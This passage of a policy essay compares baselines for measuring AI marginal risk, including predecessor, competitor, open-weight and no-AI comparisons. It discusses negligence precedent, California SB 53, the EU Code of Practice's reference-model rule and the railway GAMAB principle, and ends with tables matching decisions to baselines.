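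An AI case would resemble the mines most closely if several models contributed to the harm, such as the nonconsensual sexual images that Williams and colleagues mention. The comparison is weaker if an attacker used one company's model while others were available, because the other companies contributed nothing to that attack. The company whose model was used could still argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give that hypothetical.

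Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong when a company recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. The company would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had already taken precautions against it. Companies therefore have a practical reason to be careful with rules that let them relax safeguards in response to rivals.

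The classic American case on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio that could receive weather forecasts, although forecasts had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution, so courts have the final say on what care requires.

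A court could reject a developer's defense that its rivals' misuse filters are just as weak, as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected a tug owner's appeal to industry custom. Industry practice would still be relevant evidence, especially if no company yet knew how to build a better filter at a reasonable cost. But the case doesn't resolve causation, because working radios would probably have saved the barges. Someone suing an AI developer might prove that it was careless and still lose if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

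How courts would apply these doctrines to AI developers is unsettled. Exceptions to the but-for test vary between jurisdictions, and in misuse cases a criminal's own decision intervenes between the model and the harm. Williams and colleagues regard liability as a real risk in principle but don't attempt a full legal analysis.

### The moral premise behind each baseline

The predecessor baseline assumes that a developer is responsible for changes in its own conduct and was entitled to impose the risk it was already imposing. It doesn't rely on the excuse that others are taking the same risk. But if the earlier risk was unacceptable, keeping it at the same level is unacceptable too.

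The competitor baseline assumes that a developer may treat its rivals' choices as fixed and isn't to blame for harm they would make possible anyway. This is most plausible when the rivals would carry on whatever the developer did, and least plausible when they justify their own choices by citing the developer's, because each company then treats as fixed something it helps decide.

The open-weight baseline depends on the premise that a developer isn't to blame for offering a danger that is already permanently available, as long as the developer doesn't add to the harm. This premise depends less on what the developer's rivals do, since none of them can withdraw the existing model. But the company that published that model can't excuse the original release on the grounds that it can't be undone.

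## Which baseline suits which decision

A company has good reason to consider what its rivals' models already make possible when it decides how to spend its safety budget. A regulator setting rules for every company has much less reason to do so, because it can change what the rivals do. An auditor has to check someone else's comparison, and the public wants to know how dangerous all the models are together.

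### Budgets, audits and public reports

Suppose a company has the money for only one of two safeguards. A filter would turn away 1,000 fraudsters a year, but 950 of them would switch to a free model that serves them just as well, so the filter would hinder only 50. Better training would prevent 5,000 dangerous answers to health questions whatever other companies do. Comparing the safeguards with what is already on the market shows that the filter is worth much less than it seems. It doesn't show whether the remaining fraud is acceptable, only that this company can't do much about it alone.

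An auditor needs to know whether the comparison is accurate and whether the developer chose the baseline after seeing the results. That requires access to both models, the test settings and a dated record of the choice. Auditors often can't compare one company's results with another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they assess biological risk. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind a safety claim, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Companies could still make their own decisions but would have to disclose them. The choice of baseline would fit in this taxonomy.

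A small marginal risk may be almost meaningless to the public, because people are exposed to every model at once. In the earlier example of three developers racing to build a superintelligence, their marginal risks added up to only about a tenth of the total risk. The public needs an estimate of absolute risk, even a rough one, and some idea of whether that risk is rising.

### What a regulator can change

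A regulator should value the same safeguard differently, as a hypothetical case shows. Three companies offer equally capable models without misuse filters, and 100 people want to use one for an attack. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success with an unfiltered model and a 0.5% chance without one. A filter costs each company $3 million.

If one company spends $3 million on a filter and everyone it refuses goes to the other two, the expected number of successful attacks stays at 2. If a regulator makes all three companies add filters, and the filters work, the number falls to 0.5. The industry has then spent $9 million to prevent 1.5 attacks, or $6 million for each. The regulator could therefore be right to require filters even if the company is right that adding one alone would prevent nothing.

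A regulator that accepted the competitor baseline would in effect let the least careful company set the safety standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The European Commission can now bind companies that sell in the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

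Even a powerful regulator has to take some things as given. It can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it may have no authority over a developer abroad. If a fourth model in the example were already available to download, the three filters wouldn't stop anyone able to run it. The regulator should include that model in the baseline, but it has no reason to treat the next open-weight release as inevitable if it can set conditions on that release.

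### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report on the catastrophic risks of each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

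- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer can therefore discount what its model tells people about a pathogen if a textbook contains much the same information, but not if the only other sources are a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model.

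California uses something close to a no-AI baseline for information. Developers can discount more information as people publish more, so it isn't a fixed-date baseline. The wording is awkward in some cases, since a public website might count as a separate source even if someone copied the information there from a chatbot. A narrow AI tool that only designs proteins might also count, because it isn't a foundation model.

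The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape control. The phrase "materially contribute" may also make it harder to argue that an attacker would otherwise have used another model. Two models can each contribute materially to an attack that either could have made possible, although a court might read the phrase more narrowly.

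*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists this exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Other changes removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Opponents won the exclusion for public information, but the final wording doesn't extend it to information from rival models.

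The practical effect is limited because the law is mainly about disclosure. It determines which risks a developer must assess and report, but it doesn't set a level of risk that would block a release. A developer could report a high risk and then cite a rival's model to explain why it released its own anyway. If it materially changed its framework to allow this, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

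### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a company do less work on a new model if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe. The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the "similarly safe or safer" provision.

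A model can serve as the "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
2. The company using it as a reference has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
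3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. If it is unsure about any of the measurements, or knows little about the reference model, it must leave a wider safety margin.

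If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators, give such evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update that report every six months. It must still show that the model's overall risk is acceptable and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is valid.

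The obvious use is among one company's own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them.

The Code doesn't limit the reference to a company's own models, but another company's model will rarely qualify. The Code assumes sufficient visibility only for models that a company developed itself or for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A rival is unlikely to share those. An open-weight model's parameters are public, but its developer may not have disclosed other details, such as how it selected the training data. DeepSeek R1-0528 came out in May 2025, early enough to meet the first condition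 without a full assessment. But few new frontier models would score as low as it does, and a company would still have to meet the other two conditions.

The Code's standard is much better than a bare competitor baseline because the reference model has to be acceptably safe as well as available. A careless rival's model should fail the third condition. One weakness is the exception for models from before July 2025, which may never have had a full assessment. Another is that the Code waives outside evaluation when the case for a model depends on the developer's own comparison, although the AI Office can still run its own tests.

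The effect on risk creep depends on how the AI Office reads the first condition. Suppose model B is slightly more capable than A, the fully assessed reference, and C is slightly more capable than B. If B can serve as the reference for C, small increases could build up along the chain. If B doesn't count as fully assessed because it skipped parts of the assessment, C must be compared with A. The second reading fits the wording better and is safer.

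A reference model can also lose its status, for example if its developer discovers that an important filter never ran. A company that relied on that model then has six months to find another reference or complete the work the company skipped. Six months is a long time in this market, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

### Whether the EU allows safety comparisons with competitors

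A company might argue that its model's risk is acceptable because a rival's model already poses the same risk. The Code lets a company compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how to protect its weights from theft. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues thought it was less clear whether the EU rules allowed competitor comparisons for safety risks, such as misuse of a public service.

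Parts of the Code seem to allow companies to use rival models as a baseline. Companies have to gather information that doesn't depend on their own model, and one suggested method is to study the capabilities of other models on the market. They must then consider the findings when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also describes the risk from biological weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but doesn't specify a baseline for comparison. If a rival's model has already lowered those barriers, a company could claim that its own model doesn't lower them further.

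Other parts of the Code count against this reading. A company has to show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which suggests it is responsible for its model's whole risk. It also has to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and a rival's release doesn't change what the company's own model can do. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and to recognise the precautionary principle where the evidence is incomplete.

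The more natural reading is that a company may use facts about rivals to predict what attackers will do, but not to excuse an otherwise unacceptable risk. However, the Code doesn't rule out the looser reading. The AI Office could settle the question through enforcement or through the taskforce of signatories it chairs.

The AI Act also uses a moving baseline. It defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, a capability that once counted as high-impact may no longer qualify, even though it is just as dangerous.

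### The railway principle

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") is the European transport rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as an established use of marginal risk.

The principle gives engineers a firm standard to meet when the existing system has a measured accident record. Suppose trains using an old signalling system have travelled 500 million kilometres with 10 serious accidents, or 2 per 100 million kilometres. An equally safe new system would have about 4 over the next 200 million kilometres. If the new system had 12, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

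AI has no comparable record for catastrophes. Even if the true rate were one a year, three years could pass without one 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of one a century with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Judging whether a new model is "at least as safe as existing models" therefore means comparing two uncertain estimates, and a company can meet this standard by overestimating the risk from existing models.

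For common harms, such as dangerous health advice, a company could collect enough data to apply the principle properly. Better incident records would also help. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, and the EU Code requires its signatories to report deaths and other serious incidents. These records will provide more information about frequent accidents than about rare attacks.

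European railway rules also restrict which existing systems can serve as a reference. According to the course notes *Use of reference system*, the reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have functions and operating conditions similar to those of the new system. Its safety measures then become requirements for the new system. An AI company that followed this approach would have to adopt the safeguards of any rival system it used as a reference.

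The word "globally" suggests that a new railway system may be worse in one respect if it is at least as safe overall. That would be a bad rule for AI if it let a company offset a higher risk of a biological attack with fewer wrong answers about medicines. The "similarly safe or safer" test avoids this by treating each risk separately.

### Ways to combine baselines

The easiest reform is to name the baseline and its date, as Alaga and Chen recommend. A company might report "an increase of 1 point over the best open-weight model on 1 December". This takes almost no extra work, although naming a dangerous model could help people find and misuse it. Disclosure alone doesn't stop the company from choosing a lenient baseline.

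Companies could also report absolute risk alongside marginal risk, as Anthropic partly does already and has pledged to do more fully if industry-wide risk is high. This would show when small increases have added up to a large risk. However, the absolute figure may be badly wrong, and readers may take it too literally. A range or broad category reflects this uncertainty better than a precise number, and the EU Code accepts ratings such as "moderate". But a broad category can hide a real increase, so companies should still report the marginal figure.

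Reporting several comparisons together makes it harder to hide an unfavourable one, but it takes more work. Four reference models and three types of risk make 12 sets of tests, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies can run many of these at once, but they can't properly test a rival's closed model without the rival's cooperation. Readers still have to decide which comparison matters.

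A regulator could go further and require a model to pass against every baseline. The table applies this rule to the four baselines from the opening example. Each baseline has its own hypothetical allowance, because a limit of 1 point above a world without AI would rule out even the company's existing model.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Allowed increase | Highest permitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
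| No AI | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Predecessor | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Best open-weight model | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Riskiest rival | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A company that could choose its baseline could release a model that scores 10, but it could go no higher than 5 if it had to satisfy every baseline. Requiring a company to satisfy every baseline would also restrain the careless company whose previous model scored 9, because the no-AI baseline would limit its next model to 6.

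However, the rule can block useful models that add little danger. A model that scores 7 would fail even if attackers could already download one that was just as good for their purposes. The lowest limit decides every case, so the comparisons with the open-weight model and the rival never affect the result here. For the careless company, the decision depends on the no-AI estimate, which is the hardest to get right.

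A fixed-date baseline, or a cumulative limit on the increase in risk across several releases, would also stop small increases from adding up. But a fixed-date baseline becomes less realistic every year, and an industry-wide cumulative limit would require someone to divide the remaining allowance among companies.

The next table matches the main decisions with the baselines that suit them.

| Decision | Most suitable baseline | Evidence needed |
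|---|---|---|
| A company chooses which misuse safeguards to fund | Competitors' and open-weight models, for one type of misuse at a time | Tests of each model as attackers could use it; an estimate of how many misusers would switch; the harm per success |
| A company decides how strongly to protect its weights | Best open-weight model at each dangerous task | Tests with safeguards removed from both models; a check for newer releases |
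| A company decides how much of an old safety analysis to reuse | Predecessor or another fully assessed model | Matched tests; a list of changes; proof that the old model's safeguards worked |
| A regulator decides what the whole industry may do | Absolute risk, taking only irreversible releases as given | Estimates across all developers; incident records; the cost and effect of a rule that binds everyone |
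| A regulator decides whether a model can skip some checks | A reference model with an acceptable full assessment | The reference's report; benchmark results with a safety margin; no new route to harm |
| An auditor checks a claim of low marginal risk | The developer's stated baseline and at least one it did not choose | Access to both models; test settings and raw results; a dated record of the choice |
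| The public judges the total danger | Absolute risk, with a fixed-date comparison to show the trend | A range for the total; the main assumptions; an independent review |
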